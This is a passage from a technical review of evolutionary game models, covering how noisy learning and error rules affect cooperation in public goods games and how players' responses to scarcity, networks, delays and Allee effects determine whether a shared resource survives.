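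The model makes three predictions that a Nash equilibrium does not. People contribute more when m is higher, even while contributing still costs them money. Average contributions lie between the Nash prediction and half of what people have. If m is above 1, so that contributing everything is best, errors lower contributions instead of raising them. Anderson and colleagues point out that laboratory data show all three patterns, and that altruism alone could not explain why people hold something back when contributing pays.

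Errors alone cannot explain the effect of group size. In experiments with m = 0.3, people gave 6% of their money in groups of 4, 23% in groups of 10 and 58% in groups of 40, but the error model predicts the same share for all three. Anderson and colleagues therefore let players value other people's earnings, and estimate that a player values a dollar for someone else at about 7 cents. Giving a dollar then costs a player a net 64 cents in a group of 4, but brings a net gain of 8 cents in a group of 40. With m = 0.75, the data show no effect of group size and no evidence of altruism.

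Contributions in experiments usually start near one half and then decline. Players who adjust towards higher payoffs with random errors would show the same pattern, drifting from one half down to the logit level. But Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that contributions jumped up again when experimenters announced a fresh start after the last round. People who had only learned that giving doesn't pay would have no reason to give more after the restart.

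### Copying noise on a lattice

Copying errors alone can sometimes keep cooperators from dying out on a network, but not in a well-mixed population. Szabó and colleagues place players on lattices where everyone has four neighbours and copies a random neighbour by the Fermi rule. Two cooperators earn 1 each, and a defector earns b against a cooperator. Two defectors earn zero, and a cooperator who meets a defector earns zero or slightly less. Physicists describe the noise by K = 1/β, so a high K means many errors.

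On the square lattice, cooperators survive only if the temptation to defect, b, is below a critical value that depends on the noise level, K. This critical value peaks near K = 0.32 and tends to 1 when K is close to zero or very large. So for some values of b, cooperators survive at intermediate noise levels but die out when K is too low or too high. The gain is small, since the highest b at which cooperators survive is 1.078, according to *Selection of noise level in strategy adoption for spatial social dilemmas* (Szolnoki, Vukov and Szabó, 2009).

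A likely reason is that moderate noise weakens defectors' small payoff advantages more than cooperators' larger ones. With b = 1.05, a defector with three cooperating neighbours earns 3.15, and a cooperator beside him who also has three earns 3. When the cooperator compares payoffs with this defector, he always switches if there is no noise, but only 61% of the time if K = 0.32. A cooperator with three cooperating neighbours earns 3, while a defector with one earns 1.05, and at the same K the defector still switches more than 99% of the time. If K rises to 3, noise weakens this larger advantage too, and the defector switches only 66% of the time.

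On the kagome lattice, a pattern of triangles that touch at their corners, noise only harms cooperation. The critical b is 1.5 without noise and falls steadily as K rises. Suppose the three players of one triangle cooperate, and one of them also belongs to a triangle with two defectors. He earns 2 and each defector earns b, so one of them copies him. He now earns 3, and the remaining defector, who has two cooperating neighbours, earns 2b. That defector also copies him if 2b is below 3, which gives the critical value of 1.5. Cooperation can then spread in the same way to neighbouring triangles. Szabó and colleagues conjecture that cooperation survives without noise if overlapping triangles span the whole network. Triangles that are cut off from each other are not enough, since a lattice made of separate four-player cliques behaves like the square lattice.

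On the square lattice, the effect of noise depends on the size of the groups that play together. Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2009), in *Topology independent impact of noise on cooperation in spatial public goods games*, compare games between pairs with games in groups of five, where a player joins his own group and those centred on his four neighbours. For pairs, an intermediate K again allows cooperators to survive at the lowest multiplier, and with very little or very much noise they need a multiplier equal to the group size, as in a well-mixed population. For groups of five, the multiplier that cooperators need keeps falling as K approaches zero. Two neighbours of the same player are not linked on a square lattice, but they meet in his group, so the groups act like the triangles that the lattice lacks. Moving from pairs to larger groups has the same effect on a honeycomb lattice and on random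 networks in which everyone has four neighbours. On a triangular lattice, which already has overlapping triangles, noise makes survival harder for both pairs and groups of seven.

This result concerns the lowest multiplier at which any cooperators survive, but the level of cooperation at a given multiplier can respond to noise differently. Guan, Wu and Wang (2007), in *Effects of inhomogeneous activity of players and noise on cooperation*, find cases in a spatial public goods game where cooperation rises with noise, falls with it, or is highest or lowest at an intermediate noise level. The pattern depends on the multiplier, on whether some players are better at passing on their strategy, and on whether everyone updates at once.

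Copying can also be inexact without being random. In *Gradual learning supports cooperation in spatial prisoner's dilemma game* (Szolnoki and Chen, 2019), players cooperate with some probability between 0 and 1, and a learner moves only one small step towards the copied player's strategy. With K = 0.1 and exact copying on the square lattice, cooperators die out once b exceeds 1.038. With 20 intermediate steps and b = 1.2, the population ends up cooperating about 40% of the time. Small steps slow the spread of both strategies, but slow defection more. If learners overshoot the strategy they are copying, the result is the same as with exact copying.

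### How rare errors choose between two outcomes

In a game with two stable outcomes, rare errors can decide which one a population ends up in over the long run. Consider a public good that needs every member of a group of five. Each player may pay 1, and everyone receives b if all five pay. Otherwise the payments are lost. In a large population with a share x of contributors, the four others all contribute with probability x⁴, so contributing earns

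bx⁴ − 1

more than not contributing. With b = 10, this is positive when x is above 0.56. Players who choose the better reply therefore all contribute if more than 56% did so at first, and otherwise nobody does.

With logit errors, both outcomes persist approximately. For b = 10 and β = 1, there are two stable quantal response equilibria, one with 28% contributors and one with nearly 100%. A finite population eventually leaves either one, because a run of mistakes can carry it across the boundary between them. As errors become rarer, the population spends almost all of its time at one of the two, called the stochastically stable outcome. *Orders of limits for stationary distributions, stochastic dominance, and stochastic stability* (Sandholm, 2010) gives a formula that identifies this outcome for a wide class of noisy best-reply rules.

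The oldest version, published in 1993 by Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob and separately by Peyton Young, assumes that every mistake is equally likely, so only the number of mistakes matters. With b = 10, leaving the state without contributors takes mistakes by 56% of the players, while leaving full contribution takes mistakes by 44%. Non-contribution is the long-run outcome because it is harder to leave. Contribution is the long-run outcome only if the boundary lies below one half, which requires b > 16. The same condition determines whether most aspiration players contribute when selection is weak, because they too respond as if half the population contributed.

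In Lawrence Blume's logit version, also from 1993, a mistake that lowers the player's payoff by d has a probability of about exp(−βd), so the size of each loss matters as well. The first player to contribute by mistake loses 1, the first to stop contributing by mistake loses 9, and later mistakes lead to smaller losses. With N players, integrating the payoff difference up to the boundary gives a total loss of 0.45N for leaving non-contribution and 1.45N for leaving full contribution. Full contribution is now the long-run outcome because leaving it takes the larger total loss. In general, this happens if the integral of bx⁴ − 1 from 0 to 1 is positive, which means b > 5.

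Probit choice assumes that random errors follow a normal distribution instead of a double exponential one. Extreme errors are rarer under the normal distribution, so large mistakes are even less likely, because the exponent in their probability contains the square of the loss. Contribution wins if b exceeds about 3.7.

The order reverses if three contributors out of five are enough. A player then gains from contributing only when exactly two of the other four contribute, so the expected advantage of contributing is 6bx²(1 − x)² − 1. For b = 4, this is positive when between 29% and 71% of players contribute. The two stable outcomes are no contribution and 71% contribution, and rare errors determine which one prevails.

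| Rule for mistakes | Contribution wins if all five must pay | Contribution wins if three must pay |
|---|---|---|
| All mistakes equally likely | b > 16 | b > 3.4 |
| Logit | b > 5 | b > 4.2 |
| Probit | b > 3.7 | b > 4.5 |

When all five players must contribute, full contribution is stable over a narrow range, but a player who abandons it loses a lot, which favors full contribution under rules sensitive to losses. When three contributors are enough, the range is wider but the advantage of contributing is small. At b = 4 that advantage never exceeds 0.5, while the first contributor in a population with no others loses 1.

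Sandholm also finds the exact condition for one strategy to win under all such rules. For every size of payoff advantage, the range of population states where that strategy leads by at least that much must be at least as large as the range where the other strategy does. In the game that needs all five to contribute, contribution meets this condition when b is 16 or more, and non-contribution meets it when b is 2 or less. When b is between 2 and 16, the long-run outcome depends on how people make mistakes.

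It can also depend on when players revise. The logit result assumes that one player revises at a time. Alós-Ferrer and Netzer (2010), in *The logit-response dynamics*, extend the analysis to any pattern of revision, and in a later paper they call the standard prediction a knife-edge result. If everyone revises at the same moment in the game that needs all five, calculating the route between the two outcomes with the smallest total payoff loss gives a threshold of about b = 3.8 instead of 5. When players revise one by one, each mistake reduces the payoff that the next player loses by making the same mistake. When they revise together, many must make the mistake at the initial loss, which is much larger for players who leave full contribution than for those who leave the other outcome.

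Economists have applied these methods to collective action more widely. In Myatt and Wallace's *The Evolution of Collective Action*, whether a team of volunteers forms depends on the cost of contributing, the benefit and the critical team size. *When Does One Bad Apple Spoil the Barrel* adds that one extra player of the wrong kind can destabilise a successful team.

There are two reasons for caution about predictions from stochastic stability. First, the population changes outcome only after an unlikely run of mistakes. In the logit example with b = 10, the time to leave non-contribution is of the order of exp(0.45βN), or e²²⁵ for 100 players with β = 5, so for groups of that size the starting point matters far more than stochastic stability. Second, the prediction from equally likely mistakes coincides with a criterion called risk dominance, and Bolle reports that some results from threshold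 public goods experiments clearly contradict it.

### When exploration is common

Biological mutations are rare, but people often try new strategies. *Exploration dynamics in evolutionary games* (Traulsen, Hauert and colleagues, 2009) therefore varies the exploration rate μ from nearly 0 to 1 in a public goods game with the running parameters and 100 players. A player who reconsiders picks a strategy at random with probability μ. Otherwise, the player looks at one other player and copies that player's strategy if it earns more.

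With only cooperators and defectors, the defectors stay in the majority at every exploration rate μ. In a large population, the rule gives 11% cooperators for μ = 0.2 and 29% for μ = 0.5. Random choice alone would give 50%, so copying still reduces cooperation.

The result changes when Traulsen and colleagues add punishers, who contribute and also pay 0.3 for each defector in their group to fine that defector 1. When exploration is rare, almost everyone defects in the long run. A population of punishers can hold off defectors, but cooperators who don't punish earn the same as punishers when there are no defectors to fine, so they can replace the punishers by chance, and defectors then take over. At an exploration rate μ of about 0.2 there are two stable states, one mostly defectors and one mostly cooperators, and at μ = 0.5 only a cooperative state remains.

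A defector saves 0.4 by not contributing, and expects to meet 4y punishers among the other four group members if y is the punishers' share of the population. He earns less than a cooperator when 4y > 0.4, that is, when more than 10% of the population are punishers. With exploration, each of the three strategies has a share of at least μ/3, so from μ = 0.3 upwards there are always enough punishers to make defection the worse choice. In a large population with μ = 0.5, the shares settle at 58% cooperators, 24% punishers and 18% defectors. Cooperators do best because they benefit from the punishment of defectors, while punishers give up some of their own payoff to carry it out.

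However, the high level of contribution at μ = 0.5 owes much to the set-up. Two of the three strategies contribute, so purely random choice already produces 67% contributors, and copying raises this to 82%. *Structured populations facilitate cooperation in policed Public Goods Games* (2015) reports a similar pattern in a model with policing. Defection prevails at low mutation rates, cooperators and punishers together form a majority at high ones, and each strategy approaches a third of the population as the rate nears 1.

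Oliver Hauser, Martin Nowak and David Rand replied in 2014 that punishment does not promote cooperation under exploration if players can also punish cooperators. Going by the calculation above, this may be because frequent exploration would supply defectors who fine contributors as reliably as it supplies punishers who fine defectors. If the two kinds of fine balance, defectors regain their advantage of 0.4.

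The exploration rate also changes the effect of letting players stay out of the game for a fixed income. This option matters a great deal when exploration is rare but makes little difference when it is frequent. With rare exploration and no punishers, the population spends half its time with everyone staying out, a quarter in full cooperation and a quarter in full defection. If punishers are added, a population of M players spends a fraction (2 + M)/(8 + M) of its time with everyone punishing, which is 94% for M = 100. The population then hardly ever consists of players who stay out, but these players allow it to escape universal defection.

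### Which noise levels last

If noise affects how well people do, the level of noise may change over time. In *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2026) let β, which they call payoff sensitivity, differ between players. In the short run, two players repeatedly play a game and revise their strategies by introspection, each using his own β. In the long run, players with higher average payoffs have more offspring, who inherit their β with occasional small changes. The population starts at β = 0, where everyone chooses at random.

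Logit errors can sustain a good deal of cooperation, but in most prisoner's dilemmas β keeps rising and cooperation disappears, because each player gains by making fewer errors. In the running public goods game, each player contributes with probability 1/(1 + exp(0.4β)) whatever the others do, and loses 0.4 each time he contributes. Raising his β from 1 to 5 cuts his expected loss from 0.16 to 0.05. But when everyone does the same, contributions fall from 40% to 12% and the average payoff drops from 0.80 to 0.24.

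Some prisoner's dilemmas are exceptions. If defecting against a cooperator gains very little, a player who occasionally cooperates makes his partner more likely to cooperate too, and β can settle at a finite value.

In the snowdrift game, a noisy learner can earn more than a precise one. In the paper's example, both players earn 1 if both shovel and nothing if neither does. If only one shovels, he earns 0.1 and the other earns 1.5. Suppose the noisy player has β = 2 and the precise player has β = 16. When only the noisy player is shovelling, he loses just 0.1 by stopping, so he stops with probability 0.45 each time he reconsiders. The precise player then usually starts shovelling. When only the precise player is shovelling, the noisy player would lose 0.5 by joining in, so he does so with probability only 0.27. The noisy player therefore spends more time in the outcome he prefers, where only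 his partner shovels. In a population playing this game, β rises at first, because very noisy players often end up both shovelling or both waiting, and then settles at 5.58.

In stag hunts where defecting is the better reply to a partner who is equally likely to cooperate or defect, the population can split. In the paper's example, β first approaches 3.01, and then one group evolves towards nearly random choice and the other towards precise replies. The noisy players sometimes cooperate, and precise partners respond by cooperating too, so pairs reach the better equilibrium more often. Average payoffs eventually rise in this example and in the snowdrift game.

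Couto and colleagues also find finite noise levels under four other learning rules, mostly in games with more than one equilibrium. In three-player public goods games, the shape of the benefit function determines whether β grows without limit, settles at a finite value, or splits into different values.

On a lattice, selection can favour noise even in a prisoner's dilemma. In the 2009 paper by Szolnoki, Vukov and Szabó, players use the Fermi rule to copy a neighbour's strategy and noise level K. In a simulation with b = 1.05 and a million players on a square lattice, each player starts with one of five values of K. After about 1,000 rounds everyone uses the same value, which is close to the one that gives the most cooperation when all players share it. Selection acts on K only while cooperators and defectors coexist. If cooperators die out at every starting value of K, all players end up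 earning the same, and chance alone decides which noise level takes over.

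## Switching strategy when the shared resource runs low

Under the rules described so far, players react to income, either their own or someone else's. In the harvesting game, they could instead watch the resource and hold back when little is left. Tu and colleagues include three such rules in their 2024 comparison. Under each, a player who reconsiders his strategy defects with a probability q that rises with R, and otherwise cooperates. His choice doesn't depend on incomes, other players or his current strategy.

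A cooperator who reconsiders therefore becomes a defector with probability q, and a defector becomes a cooperator with probability 1 − q. The flow equation for self-directed rules gives

dx/dt = (1 − x)(1 − q) − xq = 1 − x − q.

The share of cooperators always moves towards 1 − q, the probability that a player who reconsiders now will cooperate.

### The linear rule

The simplest choice is q = R. Everyone who reconsiders defects if the resource is untouched, everyone cooperates if it is almost gone, and

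dx/dt = 1 − x − R.

At a rest point x = 1 − R. If any of the resource is left, its growth must also equal the harvest, so 1 − R = x e_C + (1 − x) e_D. Putting 1 − R in place of x gives

R = (1 − e_C)/(1 − e_C + e_D) and x = e_D/(1 − e_C + e_D).

When cooperators extract at a rate of 0.5 and defectors at 1.5, the resource settles at R = 0.25 and 75% of players cooperate. Defectors earn three times as much as cooperators (0.375 versus 0.125 in normalised units), but this gap doesn't lead players to defect because they don't compare incomes. The average income is 0.1875, three quarters of the 0.25 that everyone would earn under full cooperation.

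To check stability, let r and y be small deviations of R and x from the rest point. With T = 2 in the running example, they change at the rates

dr/dt = −0.5r + 0.5y and dy/dt = −r − y.

Deviations from the rest point grow or shrink like exp(λt), where λ² + 1.5λ + 1 = 0, so λ = −0.75 ± 0.66i. The negative real part means that they die out, and the imaginary part means that they oscillate as they do so. For general rates the equation is λ² + (1 + TR)λ + T(1 − e_C) = 0, with R at its resting value. Both coefficients are positive for every permitted pair of extraction rates, so the rest point is always stable. In the example, deviations oscillate if T is between about 0.7 and 23. At T = 2 a full oscillation takes 9.5 units of time, but deviations halve in less than one unit, so in practice only one overshoot is noticeable.

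A population that starts with 25% cooperators and a resource level of R = 0.5 depletes the resource when players copy each other with a bias towards the poorer one (w = −1). Under the linear rule, the resource falls to 0.19, by which time about 69% of players cooperate. It then recovers towards 0.25, while cooperation rises to 77% before dropping back to 75%.

Every other starting state with some resource left leads to the same point. The only other rest point, where R = 0 and everyone cooperates, is unstable because a population of cooperators lets any remaining resource regrow. Dulac's criterion rules out lasting cycles when a certain expression never changes sign, and here that expression is −T − 1/R, which is always negative.

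### A threshold and an S-shaped curve

Under the step rule, players who reconsider all cooperate when R is below a threshold c and all defect when it is above. Full cooperation leaves R = 1 − e_C, so where the resource settles depends on whether 1 − e_C exceeds c. If it does not, players have no reason to defect, and the population ends at full cooperation (x = 1) with R = 1 − e_C.

Tu and colleagues report this result for c = 0.5 and all extraction rates, but it does not hold for all of them. If 1 − e_C exceeds c, cooperation lifts the resource over the threshold, players begin to defect, the resource sinks below the threshold again, and they return to cooperating. The swings become smaller and quicker, and the population closes in on R = c with

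x = (e_D − 1 + c)/(e_D − e_C).

So the resource ends at c or at 1 − e_C, whichever is lower. If cooperators took only 0.3 and defectors 1.5, the paper's formula would give a resource level of 0.7 for c = 0.5, but the resource actually settles at 0.5, with 83% of players cooperating. In the running example, 1 − e_C and c are both 0.5, so the paper's result of full cooperation is correct.

The logistic rule replaces the jump with an S-shaped curve,

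q = 1/(1 + exp(−k(R − c))),

where k sets the steepness. Tu and colleagues describe it as a compromise between the step and the linear rule, and study it by simulation because the equations have no neat solution. The rest point is easy to find numerically, as the value of R at which x = 1 − q also makes growth equal harvest.

| Rule | Resource R | Cooperators | Average income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.25 | 75% | 0.19 |
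| Step, c = 0.3 | 0.30 | 80% | 0.21 |
| Step, c = 0.5 | 0.50 | 100% | 0.25 |
| Logistic, c = 0.5, k = 0.1 | 0.01 | 51% | 0.01 |
| Logistic, c = 0.5, k = 1 | 0.10 | 60% | 0.09 |
| Logistic, c = 0.5, k = 10 | 0.34 | 84% | 0.22 |
| Logistic, c = 0.5, k = 100 | 0.47 | 97% | 0.25 |

For c = 0.5, the logistic rule gives the same outcome as the linear rule at k = 4.4. Above that value, its outcome lies between those of the linear rule and the step, and below it, the logistic rule does worse than both. As k decreases, the curve flattens towards q = 1/2 at every R, so players choose almost at random regardless of the resource level. Tu and colleagues incorrectly write that a small k makes the curve approach the linear function.

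They also find that the resource can run out when k is small. This happens because, under every rule of this family, the share of cooperators moves towards 1 − q(0) when almost nothing is left, and the resource recovers only if that share exceeds the survival threshold (e_D − 1)/(e_D − e_C). In the running example the threshold is one half, and the logistic rule passes it for any positive k, though only just when k is small. If cooperators took 0.7 instead of 0.5, the threshold would be 62.5%, and k would have to exceed about 1. Whenever a rule meets this condition, there is exactly one rest point with some resource left. The stability argument for the linear rule also applies to this point, because it requires only that q rise with R and not depend on x.

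### Friendly and hostile links

Saeedian, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling co-evolution of resource feedback and social network dynamics in human-environmental systems*, call this behaviour knowledge feedback. They modify the linear rule so that players judge the resource against the level that full cooperation would sustain, and defect with probability R′ = R/(1 − e_C). In the running example R′ is 2R, so the resource looks twice as plentiful as under the plain linear rule and players defect more.

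The rest point is

R′ = (1 − e_C)/(1 − 2e_C + e_D), with x = 1 − R′,

which for 0.5 and 1.5 gives R′ = 1/3, x = 2/3 and R = 1/6. This is the formula in the preprint by Saeedian and colleagues. The journal version prints the denominator 1 − e_C + e_D, which belongs to the rule without rescaling. Cooperators are always the majority, because e_D is above 1, which keeps R′ below one half.

The second half of the paper puts the players on a network in which each link is either friendly or hostile. Three kinds of link are tense: a hostile link between two cooperators, a hostile link between two defectors, and a friendly link between a cooperator and a defector. At each step the simulation picks a link at random. If the link is not tense, nothing happens. If it is, one of the two players may change strategy. Defectors are more likely to become cooperators when the resource is scarce, and cooperators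 are more likely to become defectors when it is plentiful. In one version the links never change. In the other, a tense link may also switch between friendly and hostile, so two hostile cooperators can become friendly, or a cooperator can become hostile to a defecting friend.

A player without tense links ignores the resource. Once no tense links remain, the population freezes, typically into a camp of cooperators and a camp of defectors with only hostile links between them. If the cooperators' camp is too small at that point, the resource runs out and no player switches strategy.

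Saeedian and colleagues simulate random networks of 40, 400 and 4,000 players, with extraction rates of 0.9 and 1.9. When links can change sign, the resource disappears if players have fewer than about five links on average. Above that number, tension keeps arising faster than it is resolved, and players go on responding. The time until the population freezes grows logarithmically with its size when players have 4 links, but exponentially when they have 12 or 16. With very many links, the results approach those without a network. The starting shares of cooperators and level of the resource do not affect whether the resource survives. Networks with hubs, a few players who have very many links, need a higher average number of links for the resource to survive.

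The critical number can be worked out for one special case, in which all links are hostile and never change. As the resource approaches zero, the solution that Saeedian and colleagues derive for the share of cooperators tends to 1 − 1/μ, where μ is the average number of links. The remaining defectors are those whose neighbours all cooperate, since a hostile link between a cooperator and a defector causes no tension. Comparing 1 − 1/μ with the survival threshold shows that the resource lasts only if

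μ > (e_D − e_C)/(1 − e_C).

For the paper's extraction rates of 0.9 and 1.9, this means more than 10 links per player, and for the running example more than 2. So collapse on a network is much easier to produce with the paper's rates than with milder ones. At the paper's rates, the resource is nearly exhausted even without a network (R = 0.009), with 91% of players cooperating.

These rates also explain the paper's most striking finding, that a resource can collapse while more than 80% of players cooperate. If cooperators take 90% of what the resource can sustain, it needs 90% of players to cooperate to survive, so a population with 85% cooperators would deplete it under any update rule. The network matters because it can keep cooperation at such a level when scarcity would otherwise have raised it.

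Saeedian and colleagues conclude more broadly that more complex systems are less sustainable, and compare this to the idea in ecology that complexity reduces stability. The evidence for such a general claim is weak. Links do harm in this model because players respond to scarcity only while they are in a tense relationship. If players could also occasionally react to the resource on their own, the population would never freeze.

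### Does scarcity make people cooperate?

The results above assume that people take less when less is left. Saeedian and colleagues call this assumption "very optimistic" and regard their results as a best case. If the model predicts depletion, they argue, a real resource could fare even worse. They cite community-managed fisheries in Japan and Chile's territorial fishing rights as real examples of the behaviour. These cases show that groups of fishers can restrain themselves, but territorial rights keep outsiders away from what the group saves. This gives members a reason for restraint that players in the harvesting game don't have.

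In the game itself, scarcity reduces the advantage of defecting but never makes cooperating more profitable. At the linear rule's rest point in the running example, each player cooperates three quarters of the time and earns 0.1875 on average. Someone who ignored the rule and always defected would earn 0.375, twice as much.

People might instead cooperate less when the resource is scarce. *Excessive abundance of common resources deters social responsibility* (2014) assumes that cooperators contribute less to the common pool when resources are scarce, because they have less to give. Cooperation in that model survives only if the common resources are preserved without becoming too abundant. If the linear rule is reversed, so that players defect with probability 1 − R, the share of cooperators follows dx/dt = R − x. In the running example, there is then no rest point with any resource left,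 and the resource runs out from every starting state.

### When only some players respond

Suppose a fraction s of the players follow the linear rule and the rest always defect. Of those who respond, a share 1 − R cooperates, so x = s(1 − R), and in the running example the resource settles at

R = (s − 0.5)/(1 + s).

Under the linear rule, R is 0.17 when s = 0.8 and 0.06 when s = 0.6. If half the players or fewer respond, the resource disappears, because they are too few to sustain it even if they all cooperate. A sharper response cannot lower this limit. Under the step rule with c = 0.5, everyone who responds cooperates and R is s − 0.5, which is higher than under the linear rule but still reaches zero at s = 0.5.

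The outcome is much better if the players who don't respond to the resource copy others instead of always defecting, because they can then copy cooperators. Under linear pairwise comparison with w = 1, if half the players respond to the resource and half copy, R settles at 0.20 and 61% of the copiers cooperate. If only a tenth respond, R is still 0.08, and 58% of all players cooperate. Copying becomes nearly random as the resource shrinks, so a few responders can move the copiers toward cooperation. Under the Moran rule with w = 1, the defectors' advantage does not fade, and more than a third of the players must respond for this to work.

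*The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games* (2026) studies a payoff-based version with several populations. In a "responsible" population, low consumption becomes more attractive relative to high consumption as the resource declines. The resource can settle at a positive level, swing between good and bad states forever, or collapse, depending on the policies that set the payoffs.

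It also matters whether the players who respond can choose for themselves. In their 2023 paper, Tu and colleagues attach the scarcity response to copying. The sign and strength of w now depend on the resource, with w = 2R − 1, so players tend to copy the lower earner when R is below one half and the higher earner when it is above. The equation becomes

dx/dt = (1 − 2R)R x(1 − x).

If the initial share of cooperators exceeds the survival threshold, the resource is safe from any starting level, but below that threshold it may run out. In the running example, starting from 30% cooperators and R = 0.5, cooperation rises only to about 40% before the resource runs out. As with a fixed negative w, the pull towards cooperation weakens as the resource shrinks, whereas under the linear rule it is strongest at R = 0.

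### Late reactions and wrong estimates

Stock assessments take time, so players may react to the resource as it was some time ago. In the running example, the linear rule's rest point remains stable for any delay. Suppose R is slightly too high. Players respond by cooperating less, and if they kept to that response, the resource would end up too low by (e_D − e_C) times the slope of q times the original error. The factor multiplying the error is exactly 1 for the linear rule in the example, and corrections can grow from one round to the next only if it is above 1.

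Steeper rules exceed that threshold. For the logistic rule with k = 10, the product is 1.37, and both the resource and cooperation oscillate indefinitely once the delay exceeds about 4.3 units of time. For k = 20, the critical delay is 1.9. Under the step rule with c = 0.3, any delay causes these oscillations. So the steep rules that preserve the most resource when information is current are also the most easily destabilized by delay.

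According to the review *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (2026), harvesters who increase their effort too eagerly as the stock grows can overshoot the sustainable yield and crash the stock. In *Cooperator driven oscillation in a time-delayed feedback-evolving game* (2021), a delay makes no difference if cooperators contribute a fixed amount to the common pool, but if they contribute in proportion to their endowment, a long enough delay causes lasting oscillations. A resource with logistic growth can recover from each low point, but one that cannot regrow from below a certain level might not survive the first.

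Players may also misjudge how much is left. If they all see m times the true amount, the linear rule gives R = 0.5/(1 + m) in the running example. Overestimating the resource fourfold lowers R from 0.25 to 0.10 but does not destroy it, because the amount players see still falls to zero as the resource runs out. The rescaling by Saeedian and colleagues has the same effect as m = 2. A constant error is more dangerous. If players always overestimate the resource by b, R settles at (0.5 − b)/2 and reaches zero when b = 0.5, because half the players would then defect even with nothing left.

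Random errors that differ between players average out under the linear rule, as long as estimates stay between 0 and 1. Under the step rule, they turn the sharp threshold into a gradual one. If the errors follow a logistic distribution, a population of step players behaves exactly like one that uses the logistic rule, with larger errors giving a lower k. Errors with a standard deviation of 0.18 correspond to k = 10. With c = 0.5, they reduce the resource from 0.50 to 0.34, but they also make the population less likely to oscillate when information arrives late.

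Patra, Das Bairagya and Chakraborty (2025), in *Bayesian eco-evolutionary game dynamics*, find that misperception can even keep the resource from dying out. Their players receive a noisy signal of the resource and classify it as plentiful or depleted. A strategy specifies how much to harvest in each case, and strategies spread according to the replicator equation. The noise can help, for example, by leading players to see depletion where there is none. But this result depends on the same optimistic assumption about scarcity, that the payoffs make low harvesting the better choice for anyone who believes the resource is depleted.

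## A resource that collapses below a threshold, under two rules

With logistic growth, even a small remnant of the resource regrows once enough players harvest less. Many living resources recover less readily. Animals in a small population may struggle to find mates or defend themselves, so growth per individual falls as the population shrinks. Ecologists call this the Allee effect, after W. C. Allee. The effect is strong if the population declines on its own once it falls below a certain level, and weak if growth only slows.

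Cod stocks off Newfoundland have not recovered despite 30 years of much lighter fishing. Perälä, Hutchings and Kuparinen (2022), in *Allee effects and the Allee-effect zone in northwest Atlantic cod*, fitted four models to data from 1959 to 2017 on one of these stocks. The two models that allow for an Allee effect explained the data much better than the two that do not. Below about 45% of the largest spawning stock on record, the number of young fish per parent falls as the stock shrinks. Halving the upper limits set for the model's parameters lowered this estimated threshold by more than a quarter. A stock below the threshold would not necessarily shrink without fishing.

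### One resource, two rules

In their 2024 paper on the Allee effect, Tu and colleagues apply copying and resource-responsive switching to the same resource. It follows

dR/dt = T R [(R/A − 1)(1 − R) − x e_C − (1 − x) e_D].

The Allee parameter A lies between 0 and 1. When R is below A, the factor R/A − 1 is negative, so the resource shrinks even if nobody harvests.

The copying rule is linear pairwise comparison with a positive w, so again dx/dt = −wRx(1 − x). The switching rule is the linear rule shifted to start at A. A player who reconsiders always cooperates (q = 0) if R is below A, and otherwise defects with probability q = (R − A)/(1 − A), so dx/dt = 1 − x − q.

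The simulations use 200 players, half of whom cooperate at first, with T = 2, w = 1 and the running example's extraction rates of 0.5 and 1.5. Each time a player reconsiders, the resource then grows and is harvested for 1/200 of a unit of time. Tu and colleagues run each setting 50 times and find that the results agree with the equations. With A = 0.1, the resource survives under both rules if it starts at R = 0.5 and collapses under both if it starts at 0.2. With A = 0.3, it collapses under both even when it starts at 0.5.

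### How much defectors can take

Under copying, cooperators disappear unless the resource collapses first. A lasting resource must therefore support a population of defectors, which requires

(R/A − 1)(1 − R) = e_D.

The left side is the resource's growth rate per unit of stock, divided by T. It is zero at R = A and R = 1 and peaks at R = (1 + A)/2, where it equals (1 − A)²/(4A). If e_D is above this peak, the harvest exceeds growth at every stock level and the resource collapses. The peak is 2.03 for A = 0.1 and 0.41 for A = 0.3.

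Under switching, cooperators remain, and their share at a rest point is x = 1 − q = (1 − R)/(1 − A). Write u for 1 − R and v for R − A. Growth per unit of stock is then uv/A, and the harvest per unit of stock is (e_C u + e_D v)/(1 − A). Setting them equal and dividing by uv gives

e_C/v + e_D/u = (1 − A)/A.

Since u and v always add up to 1 − A, the left side cannot be smaller than (√e_C + √e_D)²/(1 − A). A rest point with some resource left therefore exists only if

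√e_C + √e_D ≤ (1 − A)/√A.

With e_C = 0.5 and A = 0.1, this allows e_D up to 4.58. Written the same way, the copying limit is 2√e_D ≤ (1 − A)/√A. Cooperators take less than defectors, so switching always allows a higher e_D than copying. For example, with e_D = 2.5 and A = 0.1, copying leads to collapse from any start that includes a defector, while switching can settle at R = 0.69 with 34% of players cooperating.

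Tu and colleagues treat the sustained state under switching as stable wherever it exists, but with T = 2 it can be unstable near the limit. When R is below (1 + A)/2, a drop in the stock also slows its growth, so the stock keeps falling unless players react quickly enough. The state is stable only if TR(1 + A − 2R)/A is below 1. For T = 2, A = 0.1 and e_C = 0.5, this requires R above 0.5, or e_D below about 3.9. With e_D = 4, the rest point is at R = 0.48, but a population that starts nearby, at R = 0.55 with 58% cooperators, swings away from it and exhausts the resource.

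At A = 0.3, the choice between these two rules makes no difference to the running example, because even if everyone cooperated, they would take 0.5, and the resource can replace at most 0.41.

### Two outcomes for the running rates

With A = 0.1 and e_D = 1.5, both rules produce two stable outcomes, one with a living resource and one without.

| Outcome | Copying | Switching |
|---|---|---|
| Resource survives | R = 0.78, no cooperators | R = 0.82, 20% cooperators |
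| Resource collapses | R = 0, share of cooperators depends on the start | R = 0, everyone cooperates |

If the resource starts at 0.2 and half the players cooperate, copying stops with about 47% still cooperating. Under switching, players keep reacting to scarcity until all of them cooperate. That would revive a resource with logistic growth, but here it comes too late. Some players still defect until R has fallen to 0.1, but below R = 0.16 the resource already grows more slowly than even a population of cooperators harvests it, and below 0.1 it shrinks even without harvesting. The resource would have a better chance to recover if the rule made everyone cooperate at a higher stock, or if cooperators stopped harvesting in an emergency.

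### Which starting points are safe

The set of starting points that lead to an outcome is its basin of attraction. Under copying, an unstable rest point at R = 0.32 with no cooperators lies on the boundary between the two basins. With only cooperators, the boundary is at R = 0.16. Tu and colleagues draw a straight line between these two points. Solving the equations numerically for T = 2 and w = 1 gives a slightly curved boundary close to that line. The same calculation for switching gives the smallest starting stock from which the resource survives under each rule:

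| Cooperators at the start | Copying | Switching |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 25% | 0.27 | 0.25 |
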